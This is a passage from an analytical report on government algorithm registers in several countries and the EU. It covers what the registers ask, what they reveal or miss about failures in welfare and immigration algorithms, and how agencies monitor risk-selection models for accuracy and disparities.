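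This double registration could solve the Dutch problem of purchased algorithms that neither the supplier nor the user registers. If 50 municipalities bought the same high-risk program, the database should contain one entry for the program and 50 for its use. Anyone who compared them could spot a missing entry on either side.

The public will not see everything. Providers and authorities must register high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. A visa-sorting tool like Britain's would probably be in that section, so lawyers and campaigners like those who challenged Britain's tool could not read its entry. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

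Providers initially judge whether their own systems are high-risk. A system in a listed area can be exempt if it only does a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. The profiling rule makes the high-risk label harder to avoid than under the American "principal basis" test, so most risk-selection algorithms for benefits should count as high-risk. The Act would still not cover a simple rule like Robodebt's.

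None of this has much practical effect yet. The rules for these high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them to December 2027. The Act as adopted also gave public bodies until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A benefits agency that already runs a model may therefore have several years before it has to register it.

### Duty, enforcement and staff

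| | UK | United States | Canada | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Government policy since 2024 | Executive order since 2020, statute since 2022 | Directive requires published impact assessments; separate AI register since 2025 | EU law, with high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| Penalty for not registering | No fine; a check on some spending requests | No fine | No fine; the Treasury Board can take administrative measures | Fines for companies of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
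| Independent check for missing systems | None as a matter of routine | GAO audits of some agencies | None as a matter of routine | National authorities will be able to investigate |
| Coverage | 125 records by April 2026; share unknown | 3,611 entries; defence and intelligence excluded; share unknown | 409 systems; share unknown | No compulsory entries yet |

The totals in the last row are a poor measure of openness. The American inventory includes internal tools, projects in development and retired systems, while the British standard covers only tools that affect or deal with the public. An agency could add hundreds of research projects to its inventory, as NASA did, without disclosing anything about how it chooses which claimants to check.

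The voluntary Dutch register, with 1,450 entries in June 2026, is also about ten times as large as the compulsory British one, mostly because more organisations take part. An undated count by Tesseract Academy found 136 British records from 73 public bodies, or 1.9 each, while 513 organisations had joined the Dutch register, or 2.8 entries each. Municipalities can join the Dutch register and have been encouraged to do so. The British government could probably add more entries by extending its mandate to councils than by enforcing the present one more strictly.

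Within each country, the duty to register explains little about when entries appeared. British departments had the same duty in November 2024, when they had registered nothing new, as in December 2025, when they met their target. By then they had a deadline, written rules and a team helping them. The IRS's duty also stayed the same, but the agency lost staff and stopped checking its entries. Dutch ministries had no legal duty, yet the register grew fastest shortly before the date by which they had promised to list their high-risk AI.

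The legal duty to register makes a difference once someone outside the agency checks compliance. GAO could tell Congress that the Small Business Administration had failed to meet a legal requirement, and the agency agreed to set up procedures for meeting it. The Dutch interior ministry can only encourage an organisation to register a system it has left out. None of the three registration systems now in operation uses fines, so it is unknown whether they would help.

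Finding missing systems also requires information beyond the agency's own list. The IRS auditors compared the inventory with other documents and interviewed officials about possible omissions. Contracts could also reveal missing systems, but in May 2025 the IRS had no plans to search its existing contracts for AI. An IRS official who had tested keyword searches told GAO that the approach was feasible, and the agency already owned software that could search the full text of its contracts.

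## Could a reader spot a failure from a register entry?

A reader could spot some failures, but rarely the kind that did the most harm. An accurate entry can show that a system has no legal basis, or that no official reviews its output. But few registers have fields for how often a system is wrong or which people its errors affect, so the entry for a biased system can look much like the entry for a fair one.

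### What registers ask

Das and Guha compared the schemas of 16 registers and catalogues, 14 of them national and two covering many countries. The wording of questions varies between registers, so they grouped the questions under 23 topics. For example, they counted both "human review required" and "human intervention" as human involvement. They recorded which topics each register covers and how often agencies answer the questions.

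| Topic | Registers that ask about it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Name and responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description, and stage (such as in development, in use or retired) | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
| Appeals | 1 (United States) |

The last four topics are the most useful for finding failures, and no register asks about all of them.

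The count for appeals may be too low. An early version of the British schema, the *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, has a required field for how the public can appeal or ask for a review. But an agency can fill it in by describing the procedure, without saying how many people used it or won.

The Dutch register also used to have a field for the appeal procedure. Janssen (2023), in *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, lists it alongside fields for monitoring and a performance standard. The current schema, Ministerie van BZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), has none of the three. It mentions periodic monitoring only as an example of what an agency might write about risk management.

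### Missing questions and blank answers

Das and Guha call it a structural omission when a register has no field for a piece of information, and a reporting omission when the field exists but the agency leaves it blank. Only the body that runs the register can add a missing field, but any agency can fill in its own blanks. A blank field also shows readers that information is missing, and they get no such sign if the register lacks the field. For example, a journalist who sees an empty impact assessment field can ask whether the agency did an assessment.

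The US inventory has fields for 21 of the 23 topics, the most of any register, but the average completion rate across them is only 54.9%. Argentina's register covers five topics, and agencies have answered all of them. The average American entry has answers on 11 or 12 topics, more than twice as many as an Argentine one, so the completion rate alone is a poor guide to how much readers can learn.

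A government can raise its register's completion rate by deleting the questions that agencies leave blank. In August 2023, Janssen found that 54.86% of the fields in the Dutch register were blank. Dutch entries were about 84% complete in 2026 by Das and Guha's measure. The two measures cover different fields, and Janssen's includes some that few agencies could fill in, such as a link to published code. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from the removal of fields.

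The Dutch register's website shows "Field not filled in" for some blank fields but hides others, including the description of the legal basis and the link to an impact assessment, so readers can't always tell that a field was left blank.

### Two lists of the same country's systems

A reader could try to find missing systems by comparing a national register with an independent catalogue. Das and Guha did this for seven countries. They compared names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions to generate 490 possible pairs of records, then checked each pair by hand and confirmed 81 matches.

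Of the 65 Norwegian records in Public Sector Tech Watch, a European catalogue, 48 (74%) were also in Norway's own list. The overlap was 9 of 168 (5%) for the Netherlands and 6 of 135 (4%) for the UK.

The low Dutch overlap is a reason to look for systems missing from the register, but it can't show how many there are, and it does not mean that 95% of Dutch systems are missing. The same system may appear under two names, or one source may describe a project and the other a single use of it. Das and Guha also had no complete list of true matches, so they could not estimate how many they had missed. The sources differ in what they collect, too. About 41% of the European catalogue's records are pilots, while 91% of the Dutch register's are systems in use.

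### The German audit

Germany has no national register, so Peljto and colleagues audited the two closest substitutes. Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI) lists AI in public administration and had 115 active systems in May 2026. Plattform Lernende Systeme (PLS) holds 1,305 projects and focuses on research and industry.

The auditors took their checklist from a 2025 proposal for a German register, written by Lorenz for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They looked only at what the public could see, and rated each requirement "yes", "no", "partially" or "no access". "No access" meant that an outsider could not check the requirement, as with database security.

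Both platforms did reasonably well on basic facts such as a system's purpose. The main gaps were in the information that would help a reader find a failure:

- PLS publishes no risk ratings or risk assessments. MaKI gives some systems a risk rating but no details of the assessment behind it.
- MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were blank for every system the auditors analysed, with no explanation.
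- Neither platform generally publishes details of training data or of how anyone validated the system.
- Readers can comment on each platform as a whole but not on a particular entry.
- Neither platform lists any system from the two federal police bodies that the auditors looked for.

The checklist has no weights, so a missing logo counts as much as the missing results of a fundamental rights assessment. It also measures both platforms against someone else's plan, and PLS was never meant to be a register of government systems. But these objections don't affect the finding about MaKI's blank assessment fields, because MaKI is a transparency register by its own description and its own schema has fields for the information.

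### Reading one live entry

UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and sickness benefits, began using a new risk-selection algorithm in November 2025. The public, UWV staff, the police and other government bodies send UWV tips about suspected rule-breaking. The algorithm adds data from UWV's systems to each tip and gives it a priority. For each field in the system's entry, Algorithm Register's *Risk-oriented prioritisation*, the table shows whether a reader could spot four kinds of failure: an unlawful basis, unequal errors, poor accuracy and a lack of human review.

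| Field | What UWV wrote | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category and status | "Impactful", in use | None of the four, though it helps readers find the entry | All four |
| Goal and impact | To assess whether signs of rule-breaking need more investigation | An unlawful purpose | Unequal errors or poor accuracy |
| Considerations | Tips often lack information, and the algorithm looks it up | A weak justification, since UWV names no drawbacks or alternatives | Whether the ranking is any better than chance |
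| Human intervention | Staff assess the tips and decide on further steps | A lack of human review, if UWV admitted it | Whether staff ever disagree with the ranking |
| Risk management | An unnamed outside organisation checks quality, and UWV checks its data several times a year | A complete lack of checks | What the checks found, including unequal errors |
| Legal basis | Nothing | An unlawful basis, if UWV had named a law that did not fit | Unequal errors, poor accuracy or a lack of human review |
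| Impact assessment | One on data protection and one on ethics, with no link to either | A missing assessment | The risks that the assessors found |
| Data | A partial list that includes address, date of birth and type of benefit | Use of data that is clearly unlawful or likely to act as a proxy | Problems with the data that UWV withholds |
| Technical design | Collect data, add to the tip, set a priority | A crude or arbitrary rule, if UWV described it | Error rates, or how much each item counts |

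UWV probably has a legal power to investigate breaches of benefit rules, but the entry doesn't identify the law, so a reader would have to find it to check. UWV also doesn't state whether the algorithm learns from data, the minimum the Dutch schema requires in the technical field.

The entry is least helpful for spotting errors that affect some groups more than others. The data list includes address and date of birth, which could act as proxies, but UWV might use them only to identify the person. The type of suspected offence is the only item listed as affecting priority. The tips may also be skewed before the algorithm ranks them. If the public reports migrants more often than others for the same behaviour, migrants would be checked more often even if the ranking were neutral.

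The entry contains no information about accuracy. Every statement in it could be true even if nine out of ten high-priority tips led to people who had done nothing wrong.

### The entry for a known failure

Reporters obtained Rotterdam's withdrawn welfare fraud model, so its entry can be compared with the system it describes. In the Algorithm Register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city writes that the algorithm did not process information that could lead directly to discrimination, such as nationality, age or health. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED found that being young raised a person's score. The city rebuilt the model every year, so its statement may be true of some version, and the English text is a machine translation. But a reader could not have learned from the entry that age affected scores in the version the reporters tested.

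The entry does contain one warning. The city checked whether data such as language skills could be related to nationality or origin, could not rule out bias, and stopped work on an improved model. This would alert a careful reader, but only after the city had decided to stop that work.

Other parts are out of date. The city last changed the entry in July 2024, but the entry still lists an oversight committee as due to be in place by early 2022, around the time the model went out of use. The impact assessment field is blank, although the city rated the model high-risk. In June 2025, the same field was blank in the tax authority's Algorithm Register entry for its income tax selection module.

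Rotterdam also argues that the risk of bias was limited because the model only chose whom to invite for an interview and an official then decided on the benefit. This is weak reassurance, because officials also made the decisions in the student grant checks, and that did not prevent unequal errors.

For ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study commissioned by the interior ministry, a researcher interviewed 50 potential readers, including regulators, journalists and academics, as they tried out the Dutch register. Twenty-eight found the texts hard to read, and 19 worried about the quality of what agencies wrote, including their estimates of their own risks. Many said they would believe a description only if they could see the code. Twenty questioned whether a register should be organised around algorithms at all, instead of the whole chain of decisions. Their doubt fits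 the childcare benefits scandal, where the algorithm caused only part of the harm.

### What Canada's register leaves out

The Canadian register has similar gaps. *Bureaucratic Silences* coded every entry for what agencies wrote about data, decisions, staff and uncertainty. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, so a reader needs to know what employees do with the output. The entries rarely explain this, or how agencies train staff to recognise mistakes.

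The clearest example is Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. But a reader can't tell from the entry whether an officer may ignore a flag or must always carry out a search.

Agencies describe many pilots cautiously, with words such as "exploring" and "may allow". They tend to describe established systems as accurate or reliable, and in many entries they don't mention possible errors. A reader may therefore find more warnings about pilots than about established systems, which affect more people. One of the few performance figures quoted in the study is a target to cut the time for analysing documents by at least 50%, which doesn't measure whether the results are right.

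Chinook, a controversial tool that the immigration department uses to process visa, study permit and work permit applications, does not appear in the register under that name. The department may have listed it under another name or decided that it didn't belong there. Either way, an applicant who had read about Chinook in the news couldn't find it by searching for its name.

Published impact assessments could fill some of these gaps, but few entries have one. In a separate count cited in the study, the Starling Centre at Western University found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, though some of the tools may be exempt.

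The coding involved a good deal of judgement. One researcher did the first round, and the team settled disagreements by discussion but did not measure how consistently different people would code the same entry. They also studied only descriptions, so they would miss an agency that trains its staff well but doesn't mention it.

### The numbers that would show a failure

For a risk-selection algorithm, a few figures would be more useful than a longer description:

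- the hit rate among flagged cases, next to the hit rate in a random sample
- for each group of people, the share who were flagged and then cleared
- the share of flags that staff rejected
- the number of complaints, next to the number of people checked
- the number of decisions that people challenged, and how many the agency or a court reversed

Errors by group would have exposed the failure in the student grant checks, and reversals would have exposed the one in Robodebt. Janssen points out that outsiders can't tell whether an official really checks a result or always accepts it. Publishing the share of flags that staff reject would let readers test the common assurance that a human always decides. If staff had rejected 3 flags out of 10,000, a reader would have reason to doubt the review.

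These figures can mislead without context. Suppose an agency penalises 1,000 people, 40 appeal and 20 win. Half of the appeals succeeded, but they overturned only 2% of the penalties. The 50% probably overstates the error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and the 2% probably understates it, because many people with good cases never appeal. Complaints have a similar weakness, since people can't complain about an algorithm they don't know about. Eight of ICTU's interviewees wanted decision letters to name the algorithm involved, which would help with this.

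Some governments already collect such figures. In the US state of Virginia, ODGA's *AI Explainability Template* has fields for accuracy, precision (the hit rate), recall (the share of all faulty cases that the system finds) and the results of fairness tests. Staff must update the form every quarter, but it is for internal approval, and filling it in does not make the answers public. Engineers call this kind of document a model card. Peljto and colleagues found no field for attaching a model card in the Dutch schema, the schema shared by a group of European cities or Lorenz's German proposal.

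### Reasons for leaving the numbers out

UWV withholds part of its data list so that people can't influence the result. Secrecy is reasonable for a rule that people could easily get around, such as an amount below which nobody checks. It is much harder to justify for overall figures, because a claimant who learns that 30% of flags led to a finding still doesn't know how to avoid a flag. A very low number of checks might encourage some people to risk cheating, but an agency could publish the hit rate without publishing that number. Even publishing the criteria doesn't always make checks ineffective. The criteria for the student grant checks were public, and the checks still had a high hit rate. Few students may have read them, but it is also hard to change your age or type of education to avoid a home visit.

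Privacy is a better reason to withhold figures, especially on errors by group, but it doesn't justify withholding an overall hit rate. An agency may not hold data on people's origins, though the student grant agency solved this by using data from Statistics Netherlands. In a small town, a figure for one group could also identify individuals, but agencies can combine several years or leave out very small groups.

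Suppliers may want to keep their code and methods secret. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard bought a welfare fraud algorithm from Totta Data Lab. According to written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the research organisation TNO concluded that it was hard to check whether the company met the legal requirements, and that the program gave different results for the same input. Nissewaard stopped using it. A supplier's secrecy can therefore hide a basic fault, but an agency can still count its own flags, findings, complaints and lost appeals without access to the code.

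Some of the figures would take a lot of work to produce. The Dutch social affairs ministry notes in a planning document, published by the government's official publications service, Officiële bekendmakingen, that registration takes staff and knowledge, and that many organisations are short of IT capacity. A disparity test can take months, as it did for the student grant checks, but an agency that already measures its hit rate could publish that figure with little extra work. A government could also limit the duty to risk-selection algorithms and leave out chatbots and translation tools.

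Agencies have another reason they are less likely to give. Seven of the people in ICTU's study wondered why an agency would publish a sensitive algorithm when it would mostly get questions and trouble in return. Publishing a hit rate no better than chance would bring more of both, and the Dutch schema has no field for hit rates.

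## What have registers been shown to catch or prevent?

People reading registers have found agencies using AI before finishing its safeguards, but no known register entry was the first sign that an algorithm was harming people. Registers may also prevent harm. Officials say that registering a system makes them think harder about it, but nobody has documented a case in which an agency dropped or changed a harmful system because it had to be registered.

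### What readers have found

The closest example of a register exposing a failure is Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for US immigration agents. The app compares a photo of someone's face with millions of government records, such as passport and visa photos, and returns possible matches with names and dates of birth. The Department of Homeland Security published the app's inventory entry in January 2026. According to *US Department of Homeland Security*, an unofficial online copy of the inventory, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using the app since 20 May 2025 but listed both its pre-deployment testing and its impact assessment as "in-progress". FedScoop reported that ICE had also not yet identified the app's potential impacts and was still working out how to monitor it for violations of privacy and civil liberties.

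The public already knew about the app, though, because the news site 404 Media had revealed it in June 2025, based on leaked emails. In November, EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, pointed out in a coalition letter that ICE had not done a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. According to an internal document EPIC cited, the app needed one, but privacy officers had decided that existing paperwork was sufficient.

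The entry identified the supplier as NEC, which had been an open question since the first reports, according to Biometric Update. It also gave critics ICE's own admission that the AI safeguards were unfinished, which is harder to dispute than a leak. But ICE still had until April to finish them, and the entry did not show whether the app had ever misidentified anyone.

Readers learned from the register itself that ICE's translation tool had been in use well before the register listed it as deployed. An outside expert complained to FedScoop about the delay but praised the new entry as "what a good disclosure looks like". The entry did not show whether the translations were accurate.

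Other readers have used the US inventory to question how agencies rate their own systems. FedScoop noticed that the health department had marked only two of nearly 450 uses as high-impact. The few uses it had singled out for extra safeguards a year earlier were no longer in the stricter category, but the reporters could not tell whether the department had misclassified anything. The think tank New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that Homeland Security first put 33% of its 2024 uses in the riskier categories, then 20% after downgrading several immigration tools. Das and colleagues, who found the 44 relabelled systems by comparing published lists, also found that agencies reported established operator training for fewer than one in five high-impact uses.

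British records have given readers less to scrutinise. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells reviewed the first four in *Algorithmic transparency*, and the tools seemed relatively harmless to him at first glance, though he put a question mark after "harmless" in his heading. One tool predicted which food businesses were likely to break hygiene rules, so that councils could inspect those first. An inspector still had to visit before the business got a rating.

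Almost all these findings come from the American inventory, probably because it includes questions about safeguards and readers can compare the answers from year to year. Nobody appears to have discovered from a register entry that a system makes frequent errors, or more errors for some groups than others, since few registers include questions about either.

### What the lack of cases is worth

Searches of academic papers, government websites and news coverage, mostly in English and Dutch, found no court ruling, regulator's decision or council inquiry that began with a register entry. But such searches miss a lot, because a welfare lawyer may use an entry to settle a case privately, and the press may never report a councillor's question at a local meeting.

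A rough calculation with invented figures helps show how much weight to give the lack of known cases. If registers worldwide led readers to three harmful systems a year, and half of these cases became easy to find, a search covering the four years since the Dutch national register opened should find about six. The chance of finding none would be about 1 in 400 (e⁻⁶). If registers led readers to only one harmful system every two years, and a quarter of those cases became easy to find, the chance of finding none would be about 61%. So registers probably don't expose harmful systems often, but they could have done so once or twice without much publicity. Governments that promote their registers would also have a reason to publicize a success.

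### The case for prevention

Registration could be most useful before an entry is published. *Designing transparency for government AI* argues that openness could have reduced the harm in several scandals, including one over the algorithm that estimated British students' exam grades in 2020 and favoured private schools. Officials might have found the risks before launch if they had shared information and worked with the public during testing. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what might have happened, and it depends on consultation as much as on a register.

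The main evidence comes from the Netherlands. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people from public organisations that fill in registers and from the oversight authorities and watchdog groups that might read them. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) presented interim results after 20 interviews, six with responsible managers, seven with oversight authorities and seven with watchdog groups.

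Neither the oversight authorities nor the watchdog groups found the registers useful. Peljto and colleagues cite Nieuwenhuizen's finding that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, a type of impact assessment. (This is different from the Court of Audit's 5%, which is the share of central government's AI systems that had an entry.) Regulators and watchdog groups are best placed to spot a failure in an entry, so their view of the registers helps to explain why there are no documented cases of this. But the first 20 interviews were complete by October 2023, ten months after the national register opened, and some of these readers may since have changed their minds.

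Nieuwenhuizen was more positive about the effect on the organisations themselves. She concluded that registers were "not a meaningful tool for transparency, but a meaningful box-ticking exercise". However, her evidence that registers discipline officials is weaker than later summaries suggest, and she calls the effect "potential". One interviewee thought that civil servants behave better when people can see their work, and predicted that "this disciplining effect would also apply to algorithms". The interim results also list greater awareness, better decisions and compliance among the benefits, but give no example of an algorithm that officials changed.

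In six case studies, van Vliet, Schuitemaker and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Implementing Algorithm Registers*, looked at what registers did inside Dutch public organisations. The interim presentation sets out the process in six steps:

1. The organisation finds out which algorithms it has.
2. It classifies their risks.
3. It collects the information in an internal register.
4. It reviews the text and rewrites it for the public.
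5. It publishes the entry.
6. It keeps the entry up to date until the algorithm goes out of use.

Most of the work that could prevent harm comes in the first three steps. An internal list might therefore prevent as much harm as a public one, unless officials take more care when they expect outsiders to read their entries. Some of the organisations saw the register as a way to govern their algorithms, while others saw it as "just an endpoint". Officials who start on the entry only after a system is finished are unlikely to stop that system.

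The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, is one of the keener agencies. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), ACM governance specialist Kari Spijker says that registration forced staff to ask what counts as an algorithm, and prompted them to expand their internal register and ask whether their systems were up to standard. The ACM had published 15 entries, some describing sensitive algorithms only in broad terms. Neither Spijker nor the board member interviewed with her mentions an algorithm that the ACM changed or dropped as a result. Such an example would have suited the article, which promotes the register on a government website, but few agencies like to publicise near misses.

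Even when officials drop a system, the register may not be the reason. According to Digital Government, Amsterdam has a separate tool that takes departments through the quality requirements for new technology, starting with whether the city should want the system at all. A system that officials abandon at that point would probably never reach the register.

The clearest changes to real systems followed from the American deadline for safeguards, a rule attached to a register. The Department of Veterans Affairs pulled back or retired four systems before that deadline. The threat of having to stop using a system is a much stronger incentive than a requirement to describe it.

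### False assurance

Registers could also do harm if people trust a system more because it has an entry. Peljto and colleagues cite Cath and Jansen's warning about "ethics theater", visible measures with little substance that create a false sense of oversight. In the interim results, Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet list "deceptive transparency" among the negative effects. One of their interviewees recalled that the original goal was to let citizens verify that there was no unlawful discrimination, but said it had since become too vague to determine what information an entry should contain. Another thought that organisations wanted a register but did not commit the resources to maintain it, so it became "a kind of token gesture".

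*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined how much one entry in a Dutch city's register leaves out. The entry describes Avola, a program that turns welfare law into rules and advises caseworkers on who qualifies for benefits. Eight people took part: four city employees, two ombudsman staff and two members of civil society groups. The researchers mapped the system, mainly from the entry, and six of the participants used three-hour workshops to add what they thought was missing.

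The researchers then applied a method from safety engineering. They named the losses to avoid, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits, and mapped who controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. Next they looked for potentially unsafe actions and built scenarios from them. In one, outdated personal data leads Avola to give wrong advice. The caseworker accepts it because the program seems only to apply the law, and the claimant loses the benefit. The city handles the complaint as a single case, so the developer never learns of a wider fault.

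These scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But the entry confirmed only that the city had done a fundamental rights assessment, without giving details. City staff let the researchers read the assessment, which showed that the city did not track error rates. It described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". A reader of the entry might have taken the assessment as proof that someone had checked for errors.

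De Troya and colleagues still defend registers as an important step, and ask critics not to dismiss the work of under-resourced organisations as insincere. An earlier paper on the same tool, *The map is not the territory* (2025), argues that a register should be a gateway to documents held elsewhere, so its entries need not be complete. The Avola study partly supports this. Outsiders picked a system from a register, saw that an assessment existed and found a gap in it, but they needed the city's cooperation. Others would have to file a freedom of information request, and many Dutch entries don't even show whether an assessment exists.

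Another defence of registers is that most people don't need to read them because watchdog groups and other intermediaries can, but in Nieuwenhuizen's study those groups did not find the entries useful. She still recommends writing for them if the aim is outside accountability. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study for the British government, members of the public had little personal interest in information about algorithms but wanted all of it to be available to citizens and experts.

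The charge that registers give false assurance is itself unproven. The outsiders who examined the Avola entry had more questions than answers afterward, and one ombudsman employee spoke of "the illusion of explanatory power". But they were experts, and a claimant might react differently. To test this, researchers would have to show entries to ordinary people and measure whether they became too confident.

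### Why trust is a different outcome from detection

Governments mostly judge registers by whether they increase trust. The Dutch government puts increasing trust in government first among its register's goals. BritainThinks asked which measures would most improve public understanding and trust.

In March 2026 the UK's Government Digital Service evaluated how well British records increase public understanding of algorithmic tools and trust in the government's use of them. Its announcement gives no results except that the work "provided insights" for future policy. It describes the method as an analysis of published records. That could show whether the records are clear, but researchers would have to ask people whether reading them changed their trust.

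Even a large rise in trust would not show that register entries help people find failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of readers trust a benefits agency before they see any entries. They then read one entry for a sound system and one for a faulty system, and 70% trust each. Average trust has risen by 20 points, but readers can't tell the systems apart, and more of them now trust the faulty one. If 70% had trusted the sound system and 20% the faulty one, average trust would have fallen to 45%, even though readers would have been much better at telling the systems apart. A useful evaluation would therefore measure the gap between trust in sound systems and trust in faulty ones instead of average trust.

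### How a study could measure prevention

Agencies that register many systems are probably more careful to begin with, so a simple comparison with other agencies would make registration look more effective than it is. A comparison over time would mix the effect of registration with the effects of the childcare benefits scandal and new European law, which have also made Dutch officials more cautious.

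The American inventory offers the best published data, but they are not good enough to show whether registers catch or prevent failures. Das and colleagues could link only 1,332 of the 2,133 entries for 2024, or 62%, to an entry for 2025. Agencies may have dropped the other systems because of faults, or may only have renamed them or merged them with others. Single agencies can also dominate the results. On four questions that agencies had to answer about the same systems in both years, one agency supplied 89% of the new answers, and another accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

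An experiment would give a clearer answer, and Dutch municipalities that have not yet published an entry would be good candidates. Auditors would first use contracts, interviews and municipal records to make a confidential list of each municipality's risk-selection algorithms, including planned ones, and note any faults. A lottery would then assign each municipality to publish entries immediately, fill in the same form for internal use only, or wait a year. Because registration is voluntary, nobody would lose a legal protection during the wait.

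After a year, other auditors who did not know the group assignments would record whether officials had dropped each system on the original list, removed a doubtful criterion or run a disparity test, and whether the system's errors had fallen. Comparing the internal group with the waiting group would show the effect of filling in the form, and comparing the public group with the internal group would show what publication adds.

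The experiment would have to be large. If officials normally fix or drop 5% of systems in a year, and registration doubles that to 10%, researchers would need about 430 systems in each of the three groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the Dutch average of 2.8 entries per organisation, that means more than 150 municipalities per group, or over 450 in total. The Netherlands has only 342, so several countries would have to take part unless the effect is much larger. The first audit could also make officials in all three groups think harder about their algorithms, which would hide part of the effect of registration.

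## How does model monitoring work in public agencies, and what has it caught?

An agency monitors a model by recording the outcomes of the cases it flagged, then comparing them over time and between groups of people. Amsterdam and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found unequal treatment this way before outsiders had their own figures. Amsterdam cancelled its system, while the DWP kept using its model and promised to retrain it.

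### What an agency can measure

For a risk-selection algorithm, these are the most useful comparisons:

| Measure | What the agency compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model's flags with what officials found | Officials check few of the cases it did not flag |
| Change in the data | This year's claims with those the model learned from | The mix of claims can stay the same while the reasons for errors change |
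| Disparities | Flags and errors between groups of people | The agency may not know who belongs to which group |
| Overrides | The model's flags with officials' decisions | Officials may agree with the model out of habit |
| Appeals | Decisions with the rulings on appeal | Many people with a good case never appeal |

An agency can check for changes in the data and count the flags in each group as soon as claims come in. It can calculate the other figures only after officials or courts have finished their work.

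### The cases nobody checks

The main obstacle to monitoring is that an agency learns the truth only about the cases it checks. Suppose a model screens 100,000 benefit claims and flags 5,000. Officials check the flagged claims and find 1,000 wrong, a hit rate of 20%, but they don't know how many of the other 95,000 are wrong.

To estimate how many wrong claims the model missed, the agency checks a random sample of the unflagged files and finds that 3% are wrong. That implies the model missed about 2,850 wrong claims (3% of 95,000). Adding the 1,000 it found gives a total of about 3,850, so the model found 26% of the wrong claims (1,000 ÷ 3,850). Without the random check, the agency would have reported the same 20% hit rate whether the model had missed 100 wrong claims or 20,000.

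Based on the random check, about 3.9% of all claims were wrong, so 5,000 claims chosen at random would have contained about 190 wrong ones. The model found 1,000, about five times as many.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare. The model in this example classified 93% of claims correctly: the 1,000 incorrect claims it flagged and the 92,150 correct claims it left alone. A model that never flagged any claims would have classified about 96% correctly.

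A random check has to be fairly large to be of much use. If officials check 1,000 unflagged files and find 30 wrong, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 4%, so the model flagged between 21% and 34% of the wrong claims. The check also takes staff time and puts 970 people with correct claims through an inspection. But if an agency skips it and retrains the model only on flagged cases, the model can't learn about the kinds of error it misses.

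### What a single hit rate hides

Now suppose that the same claims come from two groups of people:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Flags | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Hits | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Hit rate | 15% | 23% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged claims | 1,700 | 2,300 | 4,000 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all claims in the group | 8.5% | 2.9% | 4.0% |

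A claimant in group A is about three times as likely as one in group B to go through a needless check, which the overall hit rate of 20% does not show. Group A may make more mistakes, which would justify some extra flags, but its lower hit rate suggests that the model overestimates that group's risk.

The agency needs only a record of who belongs to which group to calculate the 8.5% and 2.9%. To find out whether the model misses more errors in one group than in the other, it needs a random check of more than 1,000 unflagged files. A sample of 1,000 would include about 190 files from group A, and perhaps six of those would be wrong, too few for a comparison.

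### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found a problem.

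The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. It chose to make the wrongly flagged share of all applicants equal across groups, the measure that came to 8.5% and 2.9% in the invented example. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, reporters calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model:

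| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those whose application was in order | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, the share of flags that were mistaken, which was higher for Dutch applicants. A city that looked only at that share could have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

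Tuning the model cannot close all these gaps at once, because the second measure equals the third multiplied by the share of applications that are in order. By these figures, that share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. As long as the shares differ and the model makes some mistakes, equalising one of the two measures leaves the other unequal. The shares are uncertain because they depend on investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

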